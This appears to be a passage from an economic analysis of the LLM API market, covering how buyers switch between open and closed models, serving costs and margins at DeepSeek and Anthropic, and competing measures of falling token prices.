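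Nagle and Yue found many cases where people used a closed model although a better open-weight model was available for less. Closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue at about six times the price, although open-weight models typically matched them on benchmarks within months. If everyone in these cases had switched to the better open-weight model, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Nagle and Yue extrapolate this to savings of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

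The $24.8 billion estimate of possible savings is the weakest part of the study. Nagle and Yue took the rate of possible savings on OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market, and applied it to an estimated $35.1 billion in total spending. They also treated a benchmark score as a complete measure of quality. A company whose failures are expensive could sensibly pay six times as much for a model with the same score if it fails less often on the company's own work. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and suggest switching costs, trust in a brand and wariness of foreign models as possible reasons for paying more, but they cannot tell which matters most.

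Lisk's student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), measured how much buyers substitute between open and closed models. Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models, and followed them for 27 weeks to February 2026. When a product's price rose by 10%, use of another product of the same type, open or closed, rose by about 1.3%. Use of a product of the other type rose by less than 0.1%, about a fifteenth as much.

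That ratio held up in Lisk's checks, but Lisk tested only one way of dividing the market. Open-weight models are also mostly cheaper, so dividing the market into cheap and expensive models might have produced a similar result. Lisk's estimate of sensitivity to a product's own price, an elasticity of 0.78, is less convincing. If it were right, any seller could earn more by raising its price, despite processing fewer tokens. Individual models' prices hardly changed during the period, so the estimate relies mostly on price variation caused by changes in the mix of models within each product.

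### Better models and the customers they take

Buyers have switched much more readily for a better model. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three model launches in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped at once, while use of competing models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became the most used of the models Fradkin compared without visibly taking customers from the others, so it seems to have attracted new uses.

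The third launch Fradkin studied is hard to explain if models are commodities. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and scored 72.9% on a coding test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 and scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode, yet it kept its customers. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or that coding tools worked better with it. Customers may also have stayed because Google at first offered only a free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with tight usage limits, so many couldn't have moved all their work to it.

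Over a longer period, customers leave even the best models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took most of the rest. Price competition accounted for almost none of the loss.

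Zhang and colleagues' result fits with Fradkin's if customers first upgrade within a family and later move to a rival's next release. Price may still matter to buyers, who had few price cuts to respond to because developers rarely changed the price of a model already on sale. Most price competition came through new models, which lowered the price of a given level of quality by about 70% a year. A rival's new model that was both better and cheaper would count as a newer version.

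OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year brought in only 8% less than before, despite its smaller share. How quickly users switched also depended on the task. In programming, a frontier version lost half its share of tokens in nine weeks, while in role-play it took seven months. In translation its share didn't decline, presumably because older models already translate well enough.

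### Using several models at once

A company that already uses several models can switch more easily, since it only has to change how much work each one gets. Fradkin found that popular apps on OpenRouter used a mix of models. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code sent most of their requests to Claude and many others to Gemini and DeepSeek. But users of such tools can choose their own models, so a mix within the app doesn't prove that any single customer uses several.

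Demirer and colleagues had better data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which records each company's use. The share of companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these companies still did over 90% of their work on a single model, so Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting. However, Azure sold mostly OpenAI's closed models at the time, so a company that used GPT through Azure and Claude through Amazon would have appeared in the data to use only one model.

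Some software uses several models for a single job. *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* (2026) describes a reseller that accepts a problem at a fixed price, tries a cheap model on it several times and checks each answer. This works only if checking is cheap, as it is in programming, where tests show whether a fix works. In an experiment on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, simple strategies using a small and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen Coder made a net profit.

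In an invented example, a cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while an expensive model costs $1 and always succeeds. A reseller that tries the cheap model once, and the expensive one only after a failure, spends an average of 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 70 cents. It can charge 90 cents, undercutting the expensive model, and keep an average of 20 cents. Trying the cheap model first saves money on average whenever its success rate is higher than its cost as a share of the expensive model's cost, which is 10% here.

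Arbitrage is possible in this market because a reseller can sell solutions to problems. This puts pressure on the price of top models even when no single cheap model can match them, but only for work that software can check. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, argues that arbitrage is impossible because a customer uses up a token in buying it and can't resell it. That is true of tokens, but it doesn't prevent a reseller from selling solutions produced with them.

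### What doesn't move with the model name

Changing the model's name in the code is a small part of the work of making a new model useful to a company. Engineers have adjusted their prompts to suit the old model, and the company's tests may check for its typical mistakes. The company's agent software may depend on exactly how the old model calls other programs. Staff have also learned which tasks they can trust it with, and that knowledge may be wrong for a new model.

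The cost of redoing this work is mostly fixed, so whether it pays to switch depends on the size of the bill. If F is the cost of switching, B is the monthly bill, s is the share of it that the company would save and T is the number of months before it would switch again anyway, switching pays when

s × B × T > F

Suppose adapting and testing a company's systems for a new model costs $20,000, and the new model halves the bill. A company that spends $5,000 a month needs eight months to recover the cost, and a better model will probably have appeared by then. A company that spends $100,000 a month needs about twelve days. Big customers therefore have more reason to shop around, unless their systems are also much harder to adapt.

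Stored caches add a smaller switching cost, which applies whenever a customer switches in the middle of a job. For an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 with a history of 200,000 tokens, rereading the history from the cache costs 4 cents per step. OpenAI's Sol model costs $2 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million tokens for cache reads. If the agent moves to Sol, the first step costs 40 cents because OpenAI has to process the whole history at the input price, and each later step costs 2 cents. Counting only the history, the agent needs 18 more steps to recover the extra 36 cents. Moving between hosts of the same model has the same effect, because one host can't read another's cache. Customers can avoid this cost by switching between jobs.

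A spending commitment can make it more expensive to switch to a seller with lower prices. A customer that has committed to spend $1 million with a cloud company this year and has spent $600,000 owes the other $400,000 even if it buys nothing more. Until it uses up that amount, tokens from the same cloud cost it nothing extra, so buying from a competitor would increase its total bill. Because the big clouds resell several developers' models, such a commitment may tie a customer to the cloud more than to any one model.

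### Customers who moved in 2026, and those who stayed

Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) reported that by June 2026, big companies and start-ups unhappy with their AI bills were increasingly using cheaper models, some of them Chinese. It also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts, partly because Anthropic might make similar ones.

Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter has risen sharply. It was about 25% in December 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. In a later snapshot, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put it at 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed. The shift across the whole market was probably smaller, because buyers who want only Claude or GPT can go straight to the developer, and Woolf describes OpenRouter as the place to go for open-weight models.

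The shift also looks smaller when measured by revenue. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, as in Nagle and Yue's data, open-weight models' 69% share of tokens would bring in only about 27% of the revenue. Closed models also may not have lost any work, because OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 27 trillion tokens in March to 164 trillion in October. Even if closed models' share fell from 75% to 31% over that period, their weekly volume would have risen from about 20 trillion tokens to 51 trillion. Much of the growth in open-weight models may therefore have come from new work that started on a cheap model.

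Businesses are also spending money to make switching easier. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. Meta was reportedly building a competitor, Switchboard, which it might use to reduce its own AI costs. The frontier developers have responded by letting customers choose one of their cheaper models for easier tasks, which helps keep those customers from switching to a rival to save money.

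A company may prepare to switch models in case it loses access to one, as well as to get a lower price. Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) describes a chief information officer at a Fortune 500 company who learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might be unavailable on Monday. A company worried about this may pay for a router and test a second model but still send nearly all its work to the first.

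There is less evidence about the companies that stayed, because gateway data leaves out most of them. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability, and note that large enterprises with negotiated contracts are absent. They expect companies to switch more slowly once they have tested and approved a model for a particular system. Some may also face legal limits on using Chinese sellers. For these customers, a rival has to be cheap enough, and stay competitive for long enough, to recover the cost of approving a new model.

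## What it costs to serve a model, and what sellers keep

Hosts charge very different prices for the same DeepSeek model, but you can't tell from their prices alone whether even the cheapest host is selling at cost. The cost per token depends on the hourly cost of a server and how many tokens it can produce in that hour.

### How a server produces tokens

To produce one output token, a server's chips read from memory every parameter the model uses for that token and do about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. The reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a chip can read 4 trillion bytes and do 2 quadrillion operations a second, and the model uses 16 billion one-byte parameters per token. The chip can read those parameters at most 250 times a second, so if it served one customer at a time, that customer would get at most 250 tokens a second, and more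 than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity would go unused.

Sellers avoid much of this waste by serving customers in batches. Each time the chip reads the parameters, it produces the next token for everyone in the batch. With 100 customers, the chip in the example produces up to 25,000 tokens a second at almost the same hourly cost. Bigger batches slow each customer's answer, so a seller that offers faster answers gets fewer tokens from each server.

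Input is cheaper because one request can fill the chip by itself. If a customer sends a 10,000-token document, the chip can process thousands of those tokens for each reading of the parameters. With output, it normally gets one token per customer per reading. (Some software guesses several output tokens ahead and checks them together, which narrows the difference.)

Long conversations make output more expensive because the server has to keep each conversation's cache in memory while generating output. Customers in a batch share the model's parameters but not their caches. Suppose a server has 640 gigabytes of memory and the parameters take up 560. If each conversation's cache takes 2 gigabytes, the remaining 80 gigabytes can serve 40 customers at once. If the conversations double in length, the server can handle only 20, and each output token costs about twice as much. Between requests, the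 seller can move a cache to cheaper storage until the next cache read.

### The serving-cost formula

The cost of a token follows from the price of the hardware and the number of tokens it serves:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

A server's hourly cost is its rent or, if the seller owns it, electricity and upkeep plus the purchase price spread over its working life. The illustrative figures below assume a server that costs $24 an hour and produces 5,614 tokens a second, or 20.2 million an hour.

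| Case | Hourly cost | Millions of tokens per hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server always full | $24 | 20.2 | $1.19 |
| Server half idle | $24 | 10.1 | $2.38 |
| Better software doubles output | $24 | 40.4 | $0.59 |
| Newer server triples output | $40 | 60.6 | $0.66 |
| Shortage raises the rent by half | $36 | 20.2 | $1.78 |

Idle time matters as much as hardware quality, so a host with an excellent server and few customers can have higher costs per token than a busy host with an old one. Marginal cost also depends on how far ahead the seller looks. Once it has rented a server for the day that is half idle, serving another million tokens costs little more than the electricity. If demand keeps growing, the seller will have to rent another server, and the marginal cost becomes the full $1.19.

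### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the numbers needed to apply the formula to a real service. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) covers 24 hours in late February 2025, when the company was serving two earlier models, V3 and R1. Each server had eight Nvidia H800 GPUs, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU per hour, or $16 per server. A server processing input handled about 73,700 tokens a second, and one generating output produced about 14,800. Dividing $16 by the hourly totals gives a rental cost of 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens.

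That is a five-to-one ratio, the same as in most sellers' price lists. But 56% of the input came from the cache and needed little computing. If the cached tokens cost nothing, new input cost about 14 cents per million tokens, and output cost only about twice as much. The usual fivefold price difference may therefore be larger than the difference in cost, at least for conversations as short as those DeepSeek was serving.

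DeepSeek used 227 servers on average, at a cost of $87,072 for the day. At R1's list prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek called this a 545% margin because it divided the profit by the cost; as a share of revenue, the profit would be about 85%. The company earned much less than that, since V3 was cheaper than R1, prices were lower at night and people used the app for free.

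Based on these figures, even DeepSeek's current prices could be well above cost. DeepSeek sells V4.1 Flash output for $0.60 per million tokens off-peak, twice the 2025 production cost, and the model uses 16 billion parameters per output token, compared with 37 billion for R1. The markup could be smaller than this comparison implies, because agent conversations are now much longer and computing may cost more than $2 per GPU-hour.

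### Why serving gets cheaper

A server reads less from memory and does less arithmetic when a model uses fewer parameters per token. Sparse models, such as V4.1 Flash, activate only part of the network for each token. However, the server still has to hold all the parameters in memory, and different tokens use different parts, so a host needs many simultaneous customers to give every part enough work. Two hosts with identical weights and servers can therefore have quite different costs, contrary to the first premise of Bertrand's argument.

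Better software lets a server produce more tokens. Storing parameters with fewer bits reduces the data read from memory, and changing how a model handles earlier tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, shrinks the cache and the computation. Newer chips usually rent for more per hour, so they lower the cost per token only if output rises faster than the rent.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to measure technical progress separately from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. They calculated the cost of running standard tests by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price, using price data from April 2024 to October 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, assuming that hosts can't charge much above cost for a model anyone can run, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining efficiency gain was about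 threefold a year for the same test performance. At that rate, a job that costs $1.19 in computing would cost about 40 cents a year later on hardware of the same price.

The assumption of small markups is doubtful, because hosts on OpenRouter seemed to gain little business by cutting prices. If markups shrank as more hosts entered the market, some of the threefold gain came from competition rather than technology. A constant percentage markup wouldn't distort the result, since it would raise the first and last prices in the same proportion. The gain also includes new, smaller models that match older, larger ones, so a given model doesn't necessarily become three times cheaper to run each year.

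More recently, SemiAnalysis analysts discussing Anthropic's accounts on October 27, 2026 said they calculate that each megawatt of computing Anthropic uses to serve customers brings in over $60 million, up from about $16 million last year, presumably both annual rates (许, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*). Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis partly credits Anthropic's ability to run its models on chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, since a company with good software can benefit quickly from each new type. Revenue per megawatt is an imperfect measure of efficiency, though, because it also rises when customers move to more expensive models or when servers spend less time idle.

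### When computing is scarce

Running cost is the full cost of a token only when the seller has spare capacity. If every server is full, serving a new customer means turning away another or delaying research, and the value of that lost use is the opportunity cost. Suppose a million tokens cost $1.19 to produce, and the customer who would be turned away pays $5 for them. Serving someone else then costs the seller $5. If the seller charged $1.19, far more people would want tokens than it could supply. The price could therefore be $5 even with many sellers of identical models, as in Kreps and Scheinkman's example of companies with limited capacity.

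Anthropic was short of computing capacity in 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter because demand had outrun its long-term supply. Its two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter. Either side can end the agreements at 90 days' notice. An issue of Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) estimates that opening a data centre early is worth $1.3 billion for each month saved.

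Long-term contracts give a rough idea of what new capacity costs. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis put the commitment in Anthropic's deal with the data centre company Nscale at about $100 billion per gigawatt, according to 许. If the contract runs for five years, the length of Anthropic's leases on Google's chips, a megawatt costs $20 million a year. Serving customers brings in over $60 million per megawatt a year, so the seller keeps about two thirds of that revenue after paying for capacity. A seven-year contract would lower the yearly cost and raise the seller's share to about three quarters.

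So the price of new long-term capacity can't account for most of what customers pay. The opportunity cost could still be higher than the contract price, because a data centre that opens in 2028 can't serve a customer who wants tokens today. Anthropic also uses most of its computing for research, and outsiders can't tell what a month's delay to its next model would cost it.

In principle, comparing revenue from different models on the same chips would show how much comes from scarce computing and how much from having a better model. Suppose a megawatt earned $60 million a year serving Claude but only $25 million (an invented figure) serving Kimi K3. Scarce computing could explain at most $25 million of Claude's revenue, because that is what the chips would earn with a model anyone can run. The other $35 million would come from customers' preference for Claude. Hosts of open-weight models don't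 publish revenue per megawatt, so this comparison isn't yet possible.

Scarcity also affects who keeps the money. When token prices rise in a shortage, a developer that rented its servers cheaply beforehand keeps the extra revenue, while one that has to rent during the shortage passes much of it on to the owner of the chips. High token prices can enrich chip owners even if model developers earn very little.

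The shortage may not last. The same issue of Parekh's newsletter shows Anthropic's planned capacity growing from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to more than 15 in 2028. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's compute commitments could squeeze margins if demand slows. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, while its customers have contracted for only $13.8 billion of future service, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. If customers left, Anthropic would still owe rent on its idle servers, so it would have a strong reason to cut prices to fill them.

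### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the document US law requires before a company can sell shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue ÷ compute | Share left after compute | Operating result |
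|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | 28% | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | 52% | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | 42% | −0.6 |

The second- and third-quarter ratios come from Sacra and agree with other reports of the accounts. Third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion divided by compute expense of $9.863 billion is 1.72. For the second quarter, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, a ratio of 2.08. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) also puts compute at 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third.

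As Sacra notes, this ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. The compute figure includes research and training, which aren't direct costs, and including them makes Anthropic's sales look less profitable than they are. The figure also leaves out some direct costs, such as customer support and payment processing, which has the opposite effect.

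The same problem affects comparisons over time. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue in early 2025. Much of the drop to 48 cents could have happened without any fall in the cost of serving a token, because Anthropic spread its research costs over about 30 times as much revenue.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of the year. A third would be about $3 billion, or 18% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives for the same period. By that estimate, Anthropic kept at least 82 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers.

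SemiAnalysis puts this serving margin at 85%, and Palazzolo uses the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If it applies to the first half, serving took about 27% of the compute bill, which fits Downing's report. SemiAnalysis also gives a "compute margin" of 41%. The filing's totals leave 45% of revenue after all computing costs in the first half, so SemiAnalysis must have used a different definition or period.

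An 85% margin is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition has pushed Claude's price down to marginal cost, but it probably overstates the markup on API sales. It covers the whole company, including subscriptions, which made up 21% of revenue in the first nine months. About 48% of revenue comes through cloud companies' marketplaces, according to 许, and any commission they charge adds to the cost of each token sold there. If the commission were 20% (a made-up rate) and Anthropic counted the full price as revenue, the margin would fall from 85% to about 75%.

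Average cost can also be much lower than marginal cost during a shortage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill that quarter, and that according to the filing, this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. An extra customer in that quarter would have needed some of the expensive capacity, so the first-half average is a poor guide to the cost of serving that customer.

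SemiAnalysis published its most optimistic figure, a margin of nearly 90% on each additional dollar of revenue, before Anthropic's third-quarter accounts came out. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute expense rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Some of that computing went to research, so the increase doesn't disprove the 90% figure for serving alone.

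Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't mean that it sold tokens below cost. On Anthropic's own adjusted measure, which also excludes stock-based pay, the margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Nolan attributes the decline largely to the short-term computing. Price cuts that came with new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million, or about 3%.

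### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts for 2026. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified it. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It paid Microsoft close to half of the $34 billion, including about 81% of its cost of revenue, the accounting category for the direct costs of providing its services.

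A loss of that size is weak evidence about the markup on API tokens. A hypothetical company that sells $10 billion of tokens, spends $3 billion serving them, and spends $20 billion on research loses $13 billion. It still keeps 70% of its token revenue after serving costs and would gain from every additional sale. OpenAI also serves a very large number of free ChatGPT users. 许 reports that, according to SemiAnalysis's analysts, this lowers the company's overall margin, but it isn't part of the cost of a token sold through the API.

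The 2025 accounts also predate the models OpenAI sells now. Estimating the markup on Astra or Luna would require the cost of serving each one, and the accounts include only a total for the whole company.

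## Price per token, per level of ability and per finished task

People who think AI is becoming a commodity usually point to falling prices, because company accounts don't show the markup on individual models. "The price of AI" can mean at least four things: the list price of a particular model, the price of a given level of ability, the average price customers pay per token, and the cost of a finished task. These can move in opposite directions. If a new model's list price per token is half the old one's but it uses three times as many tokens, each attempt at a task costs 50% more.

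### List prices, before and after adjusting for ability

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 list prices for text and code models from 86 providers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year, while the average price of all benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

Zhu then adjusted for ability by combining 4,605 benchmark scores into one scale and estimating what a model at a fixed point on that scale would have cost each month. That price fell by about 40% a year, entirely because new models offered more ability at similar prices. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

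The 40% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Six of the ten main benchmarks showed signs that their questions had leaked into models' training data. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated fall to about 29% a year, with an interval that included zero.

### The cheapest way to reach a test score

The studies that report the largest price declines track only the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given test score. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, did this for six benchmarks using prices up to February of that year. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year.

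GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53% and cost 12 cents. Between those two models, the price fell about 27-fold a year. Epoch's higher figure comes from a trend line that also takes in the models between them. The 900-fold figure seems to rest on four models released within seven months, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Phi 4. Epoch cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

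Gundlach and colleagues accounted for the number of tokens each model used when calculating costs, and found slower declines than Epoch did. Among the models that gave the best performance for the money, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute the difference to counting tokens, starting a year later and including many more models. Their coding estimate is the least reliable because it uses only 19 models.

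The cost of reaching a given score fell faster for higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the cost of running the newest frontier models on the tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were bigger and reasoned at greater length. A buyer who always wanted the best model would therefore have paid more each year, even though matching the previous year's best had become much cheaper.

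In *The plunging price of thought*, a newer Epoch report, Roodman and Emberson (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. From 2023, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The main example in Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the cost with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026 at $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. That is a fall of roughly 80-fold a year, far steeper than the 13-fold average.

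A 13-fold fall in a year is a 92% drop, compared with Zhu's 40%. The rates differ partly because Epoch followed the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covered everything on sale. Buyers get Epoch's rate only if they keep moving to the cheapest model that is good enough. For those who stay with one model, prices fall by closer to 7% a year. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, and its price per token fell by only 37% a year, so the choice of models can't explain the whole difference. The two studies also cover different periods and benchmarks, and Epoch measured the cost of answering questions instead of the price of tokens.

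Serving costs were falling too, so none of these rates shows directly whether markups are shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, whose markups they assumed to be small. Prices of closed models fell slightly faster, which suggests that shrinking markups contributed to the decline, but much less than technical progress did. If hosts of open-weight models were also cutting their markups, the comparison understates the effect of competition.

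### Why price bands hide price cuts

Du tested whether competition affects cheap models more than top ones, using 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 sorted into three tiers by market position and input price. Economy models cost less than $0.50 per million tokens, mid-tier models $0.50 to $5, and flagship models more than $5. Du estimated that prices halved in 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 years for mid-tier models and 3.59 years for flagships.

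The fits are weak. Time explains 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in the mid tier and only 3% among flagships. Du acknowledges that flagship prices don't follow a steady decline.

The bigger problem is that a price cut can move a model into a lower tier. A tier that contains only models above $5 can never have an average price below $5, however much sellers cut prices. Du's data include a Claude Opus model at $15 for input, a flagship price. Opus 5.5 costs $4, so it would count as mid-tier, and the 73% drop between them would appear in neither tier's trend.

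Du didn't apply the bands consistently either. Du's example of falling mid-tier prices starts with GPT-4 at $30, although the paper also lists GPT-4 as a flagship. The fitted mid-tier curve starts at $60.73, about twelve times the tier's upper limit.

Sorting models by test score avoids this problem, and Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they did it, with prices falling fastest at the top. Both patterns can be real, because the price of a given level of ability may fall sharply while sellers keep charging about the same for whichever model is currently best. A top model may quickly lose its price premium and leave the tier, while a newer one takes its place at the old price. The slow fall in flagship prices that Du found is therefore poor evidence that top models are shielded from price competition.

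### What customers pay on average

The average price paid per token depends on buyers' choices as well as sellers' prices. Suppose customers split their tokens evenly between a model that costs $8 per million and one that costs $1, so they pay $4.50 per million on average. If they move a tenth of all their tokens from the expensive model to the cheap one, the average falls to $3.80, although neither seller has cut its price. The average would also fall to $3.80 if the split stayed even and the expensive model's price dropped to $6.60. Applying the new prices to the old mix of models shows how much of the fall comes from price cuts.

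Vercel, a web-hosting company that runs a gateway for business software, reports in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that customers used 59% more tokens in July than in June and spent 37% more. The average price would have stayed roughly flat if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the whole 13.6% fall came from a shift to cheaper models. For example, the average OpenAI token cost 42% less than in June because 85% of OpenAI's additional volume went to GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest model in its family.

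Two months earlier, in May, the average price per token had risen by almost 20%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). It rose even though DeepSeek's share of tokens jumped from under 1% to 17%. Since DeepSeek received only about 1% of the spending, the average price of other tokens must have risen by roughly 40%. Some customers were evidently moving to very cheap models while others moved to more expensive ones.

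The monthly changes together left July's average price slightly above April's. But in Vercel's October report, which Woolf cites, the average was 43.3% of its April level. Nearly all of that fall must have come after July, in the months when OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. The timing suggests that price cuts mattered much more than they had in July, though customers may also have kept switching to cheaper models.

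The average price can also fall while the most expensive seller's premium grows. In July, Vercel's customers paid an average of 4.4 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for other developers' models, up from 3.4 times in June. Anthropic received 65% of the spending for 30% of the tokens. The four open-weight developers that Vercel tracks had 36% of the tokens and just under 9% of the spending. Vercel values every request at list price, so its figures don't reflect negotiated discounts.

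Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, tracks what US businesses actually pay. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) used early data to show that the average price fell from $10 to $2.50 per million tokens in the year to March 2025. In September 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported a further 41% fall, from that year's peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45%, but was still higher than at the start of July.

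*The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the fall in prices to both price cuts and customers switching to cheaper models. From August 1 to early September, the price businesses paid fell 38% for OpenAI's models, to 48 cents, and 22% for Anthropic's, to 90 cents. Kharazian thought Anthropic probably had some pricing power but that its edge was "wearing down". These figures aren't enough to confirm that, because a company's average price also falls when its customers switch to its cheaper models.

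The average price paid can also fall because customers' programs reread more text from the cache. On Opus 5.5, input costs an average of 96 cents per million tokens if 80% of it comes from the cache, and 39 cents if 95% does. As agents take on more of the work, more input comes from the cache, so the average price drops even if nobody cuts a price or switches models.

Caching can also make list prices a poor guide to which model is cheaper. With three parts input to one part output, GPT-5.5's list price averaged $11.25 per million tokens, compared with $4.38 for GPT-4o in late 2024. But in April 2026, Ramp's customers paid $1.42 for GPT-5.5 and $2.31 for GPT-4o, presumably because they used the newer model more for long agent sessions. *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?*, published by 97.1 The River and apparently a reprint of a Ramp article, compares the 62 cents they paid for Claude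 Sonnet 4.6 with a list price of $3 and attributes the gap to caching.

### The bill for an agent session

In this example, an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. In each of 100 turns, it receives 2,000 tokens of new input and writes 500 tokens of output. The model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The agent rereads 22,500 tokens on the second turn and 2,500 more each turn after that, for a total of about 14.4 million reread tokens over the session. The table shows the bill at two cache-read rates, excluding any charge for writing to the cache.

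| Kind of token | Millions of tokens | Cost with cache reads at $1 | Cost with cache reads at $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 14.355 | $14.36 | $3.59 |
| New input | 0.220 | $2.20 | $2.20 |
| Output | 0.050 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Total | 14.625 | $19.06 | $8.29 |

Without a cache, the session would cost about $148. With a cache, the average price per million tokens is $1.30 at the higher cache rate and $0.57 at the lower one, although the list prices are $10 and $50 in both cases. The session's mix of input and output tokens is realistic for agents. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of finance work for construction companies, about 97% of the tokens were input.

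Cutting the cache rate from $1 to $0.25, as Anthropic did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, lowers this bill by about 57%. Woolf estimates a saving of 70 to 75%, based on cache reads making up 96 to 99% of token expenditure. In this example, they make up 98% of the tokens but only 75% of the bill, because each costs much less than a new input or output token, so the saving is smaller.
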